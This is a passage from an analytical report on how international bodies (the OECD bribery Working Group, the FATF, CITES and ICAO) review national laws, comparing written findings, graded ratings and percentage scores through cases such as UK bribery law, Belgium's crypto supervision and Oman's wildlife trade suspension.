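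In March 2005 the UK told the Group that this was a "non-issue" and quoted the favourable sentence from 2002 in support. In December 2006 the UK ended an investigation into the Al Yamamah arms contract between the British company BAE Systems and Saudi Arabia. The next month, the Attorney General said in an interview that the "principal obstacle" to a prosecution was BAE's assertion that the payments had approval at the highest level. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the report on a repeat of Phase 2, sets out both statements. It also describes an earlier case in which the UK decided not to investigate payments to Qatari officials because the Emir had confirmed his approval.

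The examiners had good grounds to conclude that the mere possibility of a consent defence was obstructing cases, but this does not prove that the defence was valid. Several people they met in London thought it was not, and the Saudi case also involved alleged threats by Saudi officials.

The Attorney General also told the House of Lords in December 2006 that no one should be prosecuted in the Saudi case for payments made before the 2001 amendments took effect. The UK had insisted since 1999 that its old law covered such payments. The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates foreign bribery, later took a more optimistic view of the old law, but no court had decided the question by 2008.

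In the 2008 report, the Group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". It asked the UK for written progress reports every quarter and warned that business partners might need to check British companies more carefully. In *The UK Bribery Act 2010 and Accompanying Guidance*, Rose (2012) describes the Group's response to the delay as increasingly threatening and says the episode showed how few binding powers the Group had.

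Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, and it came into force on 1 July 2011. The Act created a separate offence of bribing a foreign public official, so prosecutors no longer had to rely on the idea of an agent. It also made failure to prevent bribery an offence for commercial organisations.

The offence for companies fixed a weakness that the Group was slow to identify. Under the old law, a prosecutor generally had to find a sufficiently senior person in the company who had the guilty intent. The 1999 review described this rule without objecting to it. The Group recommended reform in 2005, after examining how the law worked in practice, and by 2008 it had concluded that the rule was hindering investigations. Reviewers who read only the text can easily miss this kind of fault, because a statute may make companies liable in principle while leaving large ones almost impossible to convict.

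The Working Group assessed the Act in a Phase 1 ter report in 2010 and again in Phase 3 in 2012. The OECD's *Monitoring and evaluation* page on the UK lists thirteen reports between 1999 and 2023. In the headline of its 2012 news release, the OECD welcomed increased enforcement and noted concerns about transparency and resources. After more than a decade of arguing over the wording of the law, the reviewers had evidently turned to how the authorities used it. It is harder to say how far the Group was responsible for the Act, because the Law Commission had called for a modern statute in 1998, before the first review.

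### Would a score have worked better?

The 2002 review is a good argument for scoring. The Group had real reservations, but its overall verdict read like a pass, and the government later cited it as one. An intermediate grade would have been harder to quote selectively because it would have shown that something was still missing.

Written findings are also hard to compare. Anyone who wanted to know whether Argentine or British law was weaker in 2002 would have had to read both reports and judge for themselves. Bonucci and Daniel acknowledge that only a narrow specialist audience reads the Group's work. They report that participants in the 2026 consultation were wary of comparative country snapshots because readers treat them as league tables, which governments resist and can game.

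In 1999, however, a score could easily have misled readers. The Group did not know whether British law covered foreign officials, and the courts had not clearly decided. A pass or fail would have implied that the government's interpretation was right or wrong. The written finding explained the uncertainty, and the Attorney General's position in 2006 showed that the Group's concern was justified.

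The explanation was also useful to legislators, who could not have learned what to change from a low mark alone. The 2001 amendments extended the offences to foreign officials, gave courts jurisdiction over British nationals abroad and let tax authorities share information with prosecutors. The Group had raised all three points two years earlier.

A score also would not have corrected the reviewers' mistakes. In 2002 they accepted that a person who bribed through an intermediary would generally be liable under the 1906 Act. The Law Commission showed in 2007 that this might not hold if the intermediary was a foreigner and paid the bribe abroad. The intermediary would have committed no crime under British law, so the person who sent the money could not be an accomplice to one. The UK's Ministry of Justice agreed. Companies often bribe through foreign intermediaries, so the reviewers had missed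 a large gap in three rounds of review. If the Group had scored each element of the offence in 2002, it would probably have given bribery through intermediaries a good mark.

On this evidence, written findings were better than grades for diagnosing what was wrong with British law, but they did a poor job of showing outsiders how serious the problems were. Adding a grade could have helped outsiders judge this, provided that reviewers were also allowed to answer "cannot determine". The Working Group has since moved a little way in that direction. According to the OECD, it can now label a significant or long-standing recommendation "high-priority" and publicise it. A public dashboard also shows which countries are under additional monitoring. Both measures draw attention to serious cases without ranking the other parties.

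## Turning legal analysis into ratings: FATF technical compliance

Like the OECD's Working Group, the FATF publishes a written analysis of a country's law, but it also gives grades, which the Working Group avoids. Assessors compare the country's laws and institutions with each of the 40 Recommendations and rate how well they meet it, which the FATF calls technical compliance. A separate set of ratings covers how well the system works in practice. A reader can see all 40 technical compliance ratings in one row of a table, then turn to the country's report for the reasoning.

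### From a Recommendation to a rating

A whole Recommendation is too broad to grade in one step, so the FATF divides it into numbered criteria. Recommendation 11, on record-keeping, has four. National law must require banks and other financial institutions to:

- keep records of transactions for at least five years;
- keep customer records for at least five years after the relationship ends;
- record enough detail to reconstruct a transaction as evidence for a prosecution;
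- make the records available to the authorities quickly.

Some criteria have several parts, and assessors must check for each part before judging the criterion as a whole. Under the methodology the FATF (2022) adopted for its current round, they judge each criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. They then rate the Recommendation on a four-step scale.

| Rating | Shortcomings |
|---|---|
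| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Minor only |
| Partially compliant | Moderate |
| Non-compliant | Major |

In exceptional cases, assessors can instead mark a Recommendation as not applicable because of a structural, legal or institutional feature of the country. The scale does not define "minor", "moderate" or "major" any further, so the rating depends heavily on their judgement of how serious a gap is.

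In 1999, the OECD's reviewers could not tell whether British law covered foreign officials, so they said so and left the question open. The FATF's scale has no rating for unresolved doubt, and since the burden of proof is on the country, the doubt presumably counts as a shortcoming. This keeps assessors from passing an uncertain law. But a low rating can then mean either that the law is defective or that the government failed to show otherwise, and readers can tell which only from the written analysis.

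### Why the rating is not an average

Suppose two countries both exempt currency exchange bureaux from the record-keeping rules. One has a few bureaux at its airport. In the other, bureaux handle a large share of the cash, including the proceeds of drug sales. An average across the four criteria would give both countries the same score. But FATF assessors could reasonably rate the country with the airport bureaux largely compliant and the other only partially compliant.

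The criteria do not all carry equal weight, and the FATF warns assessors that the number of criteria a country meets is not always a good guide to its overall compliance. A single deficiency can justify a rating of non-compliant even if the country meets every other criterion. A deficiency that affects only a little-used or low-risk financial activity may hardly lower the rating.

To keep these weights from being arbitrary, assessors must classify each part of the financial sector as highly, moderately or less important in that country, and explain the classification in their report. They do the same for crypto firms and certain other businesses and professions, such as casinos, estate agents and lawyers. They consider the size of each sector, its customers, how much of its business crosses borders, and how far the economy runs on cash.

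Every country has the same list of duties, but a country's context affects how far a gap lowers its rating. The FATF tells assessors that a country's circumstances may explain poor compliance but should not excuse it. A country can exempt a low-risk activity from some of the rules, but it must give assessors the evidence and analysis behind that decision.

This is fairer than an average, because a gap in the rules for a country's largest financial sector does more harm than a gap in the rules for one that barely exists. But it also makes the rating harder to check, because no formula derives it from the criterion results and two teams could weigh the same gap differently. The FATF's critics dispute how consistent the ratings are.

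The weights also depend partly on the government under review, because assessors start from the country's own assessment of its risks. A government that played down the risks in one sector could make the gaps in that sector's rules look less serious. The FATF therefore tells assessors not to accept the national assessment uncritically and to consult other credible sources. If they cannot agree with the government about the main risks, they must explain the disagreement in the report and use their own view.

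### Which legal instruments count

Recommendations 10, 11 and 20 cover customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. Each contains some duties that a country must set out in law, meaning an act of parliament or its constitutional equivalent. The country can impose the remaining duties on firms either by law or through what the FATF calls "enforceable means". These include regulations and a supervisor's instructions, as long as they are mandatory and the authorities can penalise firms that ignore them.

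For example, a statute could require banks to identify their customers, and a central bank regulation could specify extra checks for customers who hold senior public office. Both would count toward technical compliance. A central bank leaflet that only advised these checks would not, because a bank could ignore it without breaking a rule. Voluntary codes of conduct from industry bodies do not count either. Assessors may still consider such documents when they judge effectiveness, since good guidance can change what banks do. Under the same test, AI developers' voluntary safety commitments would not count toward technical compliance, even if the companies kept them.

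The FATF is much less strict about wording. Like the OECD, it lets countries meet the standard in ways that suit their own legal systems. Several Recommendations use general terms such as "property" and "funds", which the FATF defines to include crypto-assets. A national statute can satisfy these Recommendations without naming crypto-assets, as long as neither its text nor the case law would exclude them.

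Assessors count only measures that are in force by the end of their visit to the country. They can mention a bill in the report, but it cannot affect the rating. They also check that the necessary institutions exist, so a country with a sound statute can still get a low rating if no agency has the job of applying it. How well the agency performs counts toward effectiveness, not technical compliance. In 2025 Belgium received the top rating for having an adequate range of penalties in its law, although the assessors found that its financial supervisors made very little use of them.

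### Belgium and the missing crypto supervisor

In the same evaluation, Belgium was fully or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 Recommendations, partially compliant with six and non-compliant with one, Recommendation 15. This Recommendation covers new technologies and now includes most of the duties on virtual asset service providers, the FATF's term for firms such as crypto exchanges. According to FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025), Belgium had not designated any authority to license and supervise these firms.

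The table shows which of Recommendation 15's eleven criteria a country could meet without a supervisor for crypto firms. The answers in the last column follow from the nature of each duty and are not the assessors' criterion ratings.

| Criteria | What the country needs | Possible without a supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1, 15.2 | Risk assessments of new financial products and technologies, by the country and by financial institutions | Yes |
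| 15.3 | An assessment of crypto risks, and measures based on it | Partly |
| 15.4 | Licensing or registration of crypto firms, and checks to keep criminals from controlling them | No |
| 15.5 | Action to find and penalise unlicensed firms | Only through the police or another agency |
| 15.6 | Supervision by an authority with adequate powers | No |
| 15.7 | Guidance and feedback for firms | Partly |
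| 15.8 | A range of penalties for firms and their managers | Partly, through the courts |
| 15.9 | Duties on firms to check customers, keep records and pass on details of senders and recipients | Yes |
| 15.10 | Duties on firms to apply financial sanctions | Yes |
| 15.11 | Cooperation with foreign authorities | Partly, but not between supervisors |

Belgium could therefore have fully met several criteria and still lacked the licensing authority and supervisor that the others depend on. Without a licensing authority, it had no reliable list of crypto firms, and without a supervisor, no one routinely checked whether those firms followed the rules on customers and records. The sector's risk made the gap more serious. The FATF described the sector as very high-risk and named crypto-assets among Belgium's prominent areas of risk. Such a fundamental gap in such an important sector fits the FATF's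 description of a single deficiency that can justify the lowest rating.

The law for crypto firms themselves was largely in place. Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) reports that the EU's regulation on crypto-asset markets had applied in full since 30 December 2024, a few weeks before the assessors arrived. The regulation applied directly in Belgium, but Belgium had not yet assigned national bodies to enforce it. The FATF rates each EU member individually and counts EU and national measures together, so it attributed the gap to Belgium. The regulation also applies in Austria, Italy and Latvia, which the FATF and its partner bodies have since rated largely compliant on Recommendation 15.

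Belgium allocated the supervisory responsibilities in a law of 11 December 2025, five days before the FATF published its report. The law came too late to affect the rating because the visit had ended in February, about ten months earlier.

A cut-off date is hard to avoid. If assessors accepted late changes, governments could keep legislating until publication, and the assessors would have to analyse texts they had never discussed with the officials who apply them. Because of the cut-off, Belgium's rating was partly outdated on the day the FATF published it.

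### From the first draft to the published grade

The FATF began its current six-year round of evaluations in 2024. It orders the evaluations by when it last assessed each country, the country's risk level, and the size of its economy and financial sector.

Experts from other governments carry out most evaluations, but the institutions in charge vary. The FATF (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund led Austria's evaluation, and that it evaluated Singapore jointly with the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, one of the FATF's nine regional partner bodies. Another partner, the Council of Europe's MONEYVAL, evaluated Latvia and Serbia.

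Before the visit, the assessors and the government identify the issues that need the most attention. Much of the technical compliance work is reading laws and regulations, which the team can largely do remotely. The team uses the visit to settle open questions about the law and to gather evidence of how the system works. The country comments on the drafts, and reviewers from outside the team check them for quality and consistency.

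The plenary, the FATF's decision-making meeting of all its members, then discusses and adopts the report. Before publication, the report goes through another check for quality and consistency, which also involves the wider network of regional bodies. For instance, the plenary adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and the FATF (2026) scheduled their publication for September or October. Belgium's evaluation took about ten months from the end of the visit to publication.

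Under procedures that the FATF (2022) amended in June 2026, the country then receives a roadmap of "Key Recommended Actions" and has three years to correct the deficiencies. The roadmap can cover more than legislation. Belgium's, for example, includes better resources and technology for the authorities that investigate and prosecute money laundering. If a country does not act in time, it automatically faces further measures, and the FATF may raise its concerns publicly. The FATF can put countries with the most serious weaknesses on its grey list.

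The FATF also put Belgium in "enhanced follow-up", the more intensive of its two kinds of monitoring. According to the trade publication AML Intelligence, countries under either kind first report back three years after publication. On that timetable, Belgium's non-compliant rating could remain in the public table until about December 2028, even though Belgium assigned supervisors to the sector in 2025.

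### How a rating changes

If a country passes a new law or fills another technical gap, assessors can re-rate the Recommendations concerned in a follow-up report. In the previous round, for example, Australia was evaluated in 2015 and had follow-up reports in 2018 and 2024. It was rated non-compliant in 2015 on Recommendation 13, which covers the services that banks provide to foreign banks, and compliant by 2024 (FATF, 2025).

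By contrast, Australia's rating on Recommendation 15 fell from compliant in 2018 to partially compliant in 2024. In between, the FATF extended the Recommendation to crypto firms and adopted detailed criteria for them, which almost certainly explains the drop. A country can lose a good rating without weakening its law if the law doesn't keep up with the standard. Unlike the OPCW's three categories, the FATF's ratings can reveal an outdated law, but only once assessors review the country again.

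The number of bad ratings a country gets depends on how the FATF has divided up its standard as well as on how much is wrong with the country's law. Australia was non-compliant on six Recommendations in 2015 and still non-compliant on four of them (22, 23, 25 and 28) nine years later. Recommendations 22, 23 and 28 cover the same group of non-financial businesses and professions, including lawyers and estate agents, so a country that leaves this group out of its law can fail all three. Belgium's lack of a crypto supervisor led to only one non-compliant rating, because the FATF puts most of the duties specific to crypto firms in a single Recommendation.

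The follow-up reports did not change Australia's effectiveness ratings from 2015. Assessors can re-rate a legal text by reading the amendment, but they need far more evidence to judge whether the system works better.

### Which duties countries transpose badly

The FATF's network covers 205 jurisdictions, and by most accounts their laws have improved a great deal. The crypto news site CoinGeek reported an FATF finding that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. A more recent FATF annual report, which NGM quotes, puts technical compliance above 75% in all major areas of the FATF's work. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the FATF revised its Recommendations in 2012 and adopted a new methodology in 2013.

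As of 26 May 2026, the FATF's (2026) ratings table lists only seven countries assessed in the new round, which uses the 2022 methodology.

| Country | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 14 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Belgium | 13 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Italy | 18 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Latvia | 13 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 24 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbia | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
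| Singapore | 24 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 142 | 18 | 1 |

About 93% of the 280 ratings are in the top two grades, but more than half of all the ratings are "largely compliant", the lower of the two. Assessors usually find something missing, but they usually consider it minor. If the FATF passed only complete laws, as the OPCW in effect does with its top group, these countries would have failed on 161 of the 280 ratings, mostly because of small gaps.

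Four Recommendations account for 11 of the 19 lower ratings. Recommendations 8, 24 and 25 have three each, and Recommendation 13 has two. No other Recommendation has more than one.

Recommendations 24 and 25 require countries to make sure authorities can find out who really owns or controls a company or a trust. Belgium, Italy and Singapore were rated partially compliant on companies, and Latvia, Serbia and Singapore on trusts. Singapore had as many top ratings as any of the seven countries, and these two Recommendations were its only ones rated below "largely compliant". Rules on ownership are hard to write because they involve company law, trust law and public registers, and the information has to be accurate as well as available. The assessors called Belgium's ownership register useful but wanted better checks on its data.

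Recommendation 8 concerns the abuse of non-profit organisations to finance terrorism. A country can fall short by regulating charities too much as well as too little, because the FATF says that protective measures should not disrupt or discourage legitimate charitable work. Assessors who used only a checklist of required controls would miss excessive regulation.

The FATF had also changed all three of these Recommendations shortly before the new round, Recommendation 24 in 2022 and the other two in 2023. Some of the low ratings may therefore be due to countries not having updated their laws yet, and may improve as parliaments do so.

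Seven countries are too few to establish a worldwide pattern. Four are in the EU and share much of their law on money laundering, and none is a low-income country. The ratings cover institutions as well as legal texts, so a low rating does not always mean that a statute is badly written.

The number of criteria in each Recommendation may also affect the results, because a country with even one minor shortcoming cannot be rated compliant, and a longer list gives assessors more chances to find one. All seven countries were compliant on Recommendation 21, which has only two criteria, one protecting people who report suspicions in good faith and one forbidding them to warn the customer. On Recommendation 40, which has about twenty criteria on cooperation with foreign authorities, all seven were only largely compliant. Another possible reason for the difference is that cooperation is harder to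 legislate for.

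## When a secretariat does the grading: wildlife trade and aviation safety

In the FATF and the OECD's Working Group, governments lend most of the assessors and approve the result. In two other regimes, the organisation's own secretariat decides the grade. The secretariat of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, reads each party's wildlife law and puts it in one of three categories. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that some proposals for an AI regulator use as a model, audits how well each state oversees aviation safety and gives the state a percentage score.

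### Four powers in a wildlife law

CITES covers about 41,000 species of animals and plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*, and controls trade in them mainly through permits. A dealer exporting a listed parrot generally needs a permit from the country's Management Authority, and a Scientific Authority must first advise that the export will not harm the survival of the species. Shipping the bird without a permit is an offence only if national law makes it one.

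The parties set up the National Legislation Project in 1992 to find countries whose laws fall short. As CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025) explains, a law must give the state the authority to:

- designate at least one Management Authority and one Scientific Authority;
- prohibit trade that violates the Convention;
- penalise such trade;
- confiscate specimens that someone has illegally traded or possessed.

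A country needs all four. If its law bans illegal trade but sets no penalty, a smuggler caught by customs officers can try again. If the law sets a fine but does not allow confiscation, a dealer can pay the fine and keep a shipment worth far more.

Each requirement has several components. The Secretariat checks the law against them, consults the government, and assigns a category. It gives new parties eight years before doing so.

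| Category | Secretariat's view of the law | Parties, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generally meets the requirements | 117 (63%) |
| 2 | Generally does not meet all of them | 47 (25%) |
| 3 | Generally does not meet them | 20 (11%) |
| None yet | Party joined less than eight years ago | 1 (1%) |

The OPCW also sorts laws into three groups, but it classifies most of them using a table that the government fills in. CITES staff read far more legal text. Between November 2023 and the end of 2024, they gave full analyses or comments on draft laws to 43 parties and one dependent territory.

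A country can miss Category 1 because of a single gap. Belize's legislation was ready for Category 1 except that the government had not officially designated a Scientific Authority, and it had sent no update on this since August 2023. Category 2 covers both countries in that position and countries whose laws meet only one of the four requirements.

A Category 1 grade can also become outdated. The parties urge countries in Categories 2 and 3 to submit details of their new measures as soon as possible, but only encourage those in Category 1 to report later changes. A country that weakened a good law might therefore keep its grade for some time.

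### Suspending trade with a country that has no adequate law

The Secretariat grades laws and advises governments, but it cannot penalise anyone. The Standing Committee, a group of governments that represents the parties between their conferences, decides on penalties. It can warn countries that report no progress and single out countries for priority attention, for instance because they joined long ago, trade heavily in wildlife or have already received help with drafting. As a last resort, it can recommend that all parties suspend commercial trade in CITES-listed species with a country.

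A suspension takes effect 60 days after the Committee agrees on it, unless by then the country has adopted adequate measures or taken "significant and substantive steps" towards them. The rule was stricter in an earlier CITES decision, under which the Committee "shall recommend" a suspension for parties that had failed to act. Under the 2022 version, the Committee's measures "may include" one. At their 2025 conference, the parties adopted further decisions on national laws and the scope of suspensions, which InforMEA lists.

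Oman moved from Category 3 to Category 2 after a suspension. The Committee had warned it in 2018 and 2019. Oman replied in February 2020 that a draft law was awaiting approval, and gave the same update in July 2023. The Committee recommended a suspension that November. Oman then reported that it had shortened the draft from 40 articles to 21 and would address some of the Secretariat's comments in later, undated regulations. The Secretariat could not obtain the text because the draft was before the Shura Council, part of Oman's legislature. The Secretariat decided that the law alone would not meet the requirements, and the suspension took effect on 10 January 2024.

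Oman adopted the law on 15 October 2024. The Secretariat raised Oman to Category 2 rather than Category 1 because the regulations were still in draft. It had already approved their content and said it would move Oman to Category 1 and withdraw the suspension once they were adopted. In December 2024 Oman expected that to happen in October 2025, three months later than it had previously said.

The suspension probably sped up the work, since Oman passed the law within a year of the Committee's decision after nearly four years with little visible progress. But in the same period Oman received more advice from the Secretariat than any other party did, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pressure from that of the help.

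The Committee recommended suspensions for at least five other countries at the same meeting. Sierra Leone avoided suspension and then adopted a law that put it in Category 1. Congo avoided it by revising its draft three times, and promised to pass the law in early 2025. The Comoros sent a new draft only on 30 January 2024, about three weeks after Oman's suspension began. The Secretariat accepted the draft as significant progress, so the suspension did not take effect, but the Comoros then stopped communicating. The suspensions of Dominica and Libya took effect, and by the end of 2024 the Secretariat had seen no legislative progress from either country.

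The exception for "significant and substantive steps" lets a government postpone suspension. Mongolia avoided it in 2022 by showing evidence of progress, and in 2023 by sending an update just before the Committee met. The Secretariat complained that Mongolia's reports seemed to have "only aimed at avoiding" the penalty, and asked the Committee to consider measures again. But without the exception, the Committee would have to punish even a country whose bill was a month from a final vote.

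A suspension can also last for years without producing a law. The suspensions against Djibouti and Somalia began in 2004 and Liberia's in 2016, and all three were still in force at the end of 2024. A trade suspension puts little pressure on a government that earns almost nothing from legal wildlife exports, and it doesn't help a country such as Somalia, which may lack the lawyers and working parliament needed to pass a law.

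### Aviation: eight elements and one percentage

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, states generally accept one another's certificates for aircraft and crews if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Passengers in one country therefore depend on how carefully another country licenses pilots and inspects airlines. In 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s, ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which audits governments' oversight of aviation rather than the airlines. In 2013, ICAO changed the programme from periodic audits to continuous monitoring.

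The audit covers eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system. The first two cover the law itself, and the other six cover the institutions and procedures that apply it. The scores in the table are averages for 159 of ICAO's 193 member states and come from its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
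|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | An aviation act that allows oversight and enforcement and gives inspectors access | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules that conform to ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | Agencies with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
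| 5. Technical guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of those already approved | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A process to correct problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Auditors get these scores by working through a standard list of protocol questions, which had 790 questions in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. For example, a country that does not design or manufacture aircraft need not answer the questions on those activities. Auditors mark a question "not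 satisfactory" if the state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies.

ICAO calls the score "effective implementation" and calculates it as follows:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Despite its name, the score measures a state's capacity for oversight, and much of the score depends on laws, staffing and written procedures. A state gets no partial credit on a question. To change an answer to "satisfactory", it must correct every deficiency the auditors recorded under that question, and ICAO must verify the evidence. For questions about legislation, ICAO's experts can often verify it without visiting the country.

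The overall average rose from 62.47% to 68.67% in ten years. But ICAO (2025) told its member states that the average at the end of 2024 was 67.71%, so a difference of one point means little.

The auditors also ask whether a country can keep its law up to date. About a third of states have no comprehensive procedure for amending their aviation laws or regulations promptly when ICAO changes its standards. The Chicago Convention lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference, which at least warns other countries of the gap. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for giving this notice.

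A standard list of questions also encourages governments to tailor their documents to the questions. ICAO reports that states' manuals for air navigation inspectors often mirror its protocol questions instead of explaining what the inspectors should verify and how.

### A score of 99.9% without the power to inspect

ICAO's standards require aviation law to give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records. Suppose 700 questions apply to each of two imaginary countries, and one of the questions is about this access.

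Country A's law does not give inspectors access, so an airline there can legally refuse to let an inspector into its hangar. The country passes the other 699 questions, and its score is 699 ÷ 700, or 99.9%. Country B's law gives inspectors access, but the country fails 35 less important questions, such as those on the format of training records. Its score is 665 ÷ 700, or 95%. Country A scores almost five points higher despite the more serious gap in its law.

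Scoring each element separately helps only a little. If Country A fails one of 20 questions on primary legislation, it still gets 95% for that element, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which question it failed.

The missing power might also lower the score on other questions. If inspectors in Country A could not do their work, auditors might fail it on another 100 questions about surveillance and the correction of safety problems, reducing its score to 599 ÷ 700, or 85.6%. But airlines may have let inspectors in voluntarily so far, in which case the gap in the law would matter only when an airline had something to hide and refused entry. Auditors would find regular inspections and could reasonably mark those questions satisfactory.

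Every question counts equally, so the people who write the list also set the weights, intentionally or not. Ten questions on ground handling count ten times as much as one on access. ICAO's *Recommendations made by the Group of Experts* therefore said that the audit could measure a state's capability only if its questions were "focused, balanced, and comprehensive".

ICAO has two partial remedies. It calculates a separate score for priority questions, those that significantly affect flight safety, and it tells states with low scores to correct the problems urgently. But if there were 100 priority questions, a country that failed only the one on access would still score 99%.

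The other remedy is a public flag outside the score, called a significant safety concern. ICAO raises one when a state lets an airline or other operator keep an approval without meeting minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO had raised eleven in the previous three years, and states had resolved five. A flag can draw attention to a serious danger even in a state with a high score. But auditors must first find an operator that should not have its approval, so a gap in the statute might not trigger a flag.

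The CITES Secretariat would handle Country A's problem differently. A wildlife law that lacked only the power to confiscate would meet three of the four requirements, or 75%, but could not enter Category 1. The FATF can also give its lowest rating for one fundamental gap. Both methods stop a country from offsetting a missing power with good marks elsewhere, although CITES then learns less about the strengths of the rest of the law.

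### Staff or peers?

Peers do some of ICAO's auditing. ICAO has too few staff to meet demand, and 31 states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have lent experts to its roster of 114 auditors. But ICAO trains the auditors, checks the evidence at its headquarters and decides the score, whereas other governments must approve an OECD report or a FATF rating.

CITES, ICAO, the OECD and the FATF grade different things in different fields, so comparing their results would not prove that one kind of assessor is better, though each arrangement has recognisable strengths.

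Secretariat staff become expert in one type of law by reading many examples of it. The CITES Secretariat offers drafters a model law, and in July 2024 it returned comments on Oman's draft regulations within a day. The Secretariat is less likely to know how a particular country's judges would interpret a statute, or whether prosecutors there have found the statute unusable. The judge, lawyers and police inspector who reviewed British bribery law in 2008 were better prepared to ask such questions.

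A permanent staff should also grade more consistently, since the same people apply the same criteria to every country. When Oman asked the Committee to lift its suspension, the Secretariat replied that it had judged Oman by the criteria it used for every other party. FATF teams, by contrast, change from one country to the next and have to decide for themselves how serious each gap is.

Even with standard questions, results can vary between audits. ICAO could compare a state's latest audit with an earlier one in 89 cases between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO treats the overall rise as a sign that its audits work, but its figures do not show whether the 39 scores fell because oversight had deteriorated, the questions had changed or different auditors had judged the evidence differently.

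Secretariat review probably costs less per law, especially if staff can work from documents. A peer review involves officials from several governments, a visit and long meetings to approve the report. But the governments that lend the experts pay much of the cost of peer review, while a secretariat needs its own budget. The CITES committee that oversees this work faced a "widening disconnect between workloads and resources" in February 2025, IISD reports. That December the parties approved a budget increase of 6.98% for 2026 to 2028, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The Secretariat also relied on money from the EU, Switzerland and the United States for its help with national laws.

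This reliance on contributions can weaken a secretariat's independence, which is one of its main advantages. Its staff do not expect the country they are grading to grade them next, and no ally of that country can block the result. ICAO, for example, kept Russia on its list of unresolved safety concerns along with much smaller states. But it acknowledges that its audits increasingly depend on voluntary money and borrowed experts, and a government that supplies either could withdraw it after a bad result.

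Governments can also delay the assessment. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO postponed ten safety audits or related activities at states' request, and states asked to postpone about 30% of its separate security audits. ICAO's manual now lets it respond to a postponement request by formally demanding information and then, if appropriate, issuing a significant safety concern.

Criticism from peer governments carries more political weight than criticism from a secretariat. A minister can dismiss a secretariat's view as the opinion of officials, but the joint judgement of governments the country trades and negotiates with is harder to dismiss. Even so, the UK took eight years to pass the bribery statute its peers had asked for in 2002. CITES gets some of this weight by letting a committee of governments decide the penalty, and ICAO relies on other states to decide whether to restrict a flagged country's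 airlines.

A secretariat is best suited to checking whether a law contains a list of specific powers, because its staff can do this often, cheaply and in the same way for every country. Peer review is worth the extra expense when the answer depends on how courts and prosecutors use the law, or when governments must be willing to act on a bad grade. A regime can divide the work this way, as CITES partly does, but its members then have to accept the staff's reading of the law. If members reopen the legal analysis each time a country faces a penalty, that country's allies get another chance to defend it.

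## Laws on paper and laws in use

A secretariat can read a wildlife law and confirm that customs officers may confiscate smuggled ivory, but it cannot tell from the text whether they ever do, which is a question of effectiveness.

Effectiveness covers both whether officials apply a law and whether the intended results occur, and either can happen without the other. Inspectors may visit every casino in a country while criminals go on laundering money at the tables. A country may be nearly free of foreign bribery only because its few exporters sell in places where no one asks for bribes. The FATF defines effectiveness by results, as the extent to which a country achieves defined outcomes, but several of those outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers, are things that officials do.

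### What a count of cases can hide

The number of cases is the easiest evidence to collect, but a low number does not necessarily mean that a law is failing. A French law of 2016, known as Sapin II, requires large companies to run anti-corruption programmes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for July 2026* (2026), the French authorities imposed their first fines under it only in July 2026, €350,000 on a company and €60,000 on its legal representative. During the almost ten years without fines, the authorities had been inspecting companies, and many companies may have set up programmes because of the law. The absence of fines is a bad sign only if companies also ignore the duty to run a programme. At least one did, since the company fined in 2026 had failed to meet seven of its eight obligations.

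A high number of convictions can mislead too. Prosecutors might win ten cases a year under a statute that covers bribes to foreign ministers but not to managers of state-owned companies, while exporters bribe the managers instead. Reviewers therefore need to check how much of the likely wrongdoing the law covers. They also need to check who the defendants are, because a government can get many convictions by prosecuting only its opponents.

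Prosecutors can sometimes get round a poor bribery law by charging a different offence, such as false accounting or money laundering. A reviewer who looked only at bribery convictions would then underrate the country's enforcement.

The hardest country to assess is one with no bribery prosecutions and perhaps no offenders. Reviewers can look for signs of bribery that do not depend on its police, such as press reports, requests for help from foreign prosecutors, and the markets in which its companies operate. If foreign prosecutors have named one of its companies, the lack of a case at home reflects badly on the country's authorities. If there are no such signs, reviewers can still ask tax inspectors what they would do with a suspicious invoice. These checks show whether officials would be likely to notice bribery, though they cannot prove that there is none.

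### The FATF's eleven outcomes

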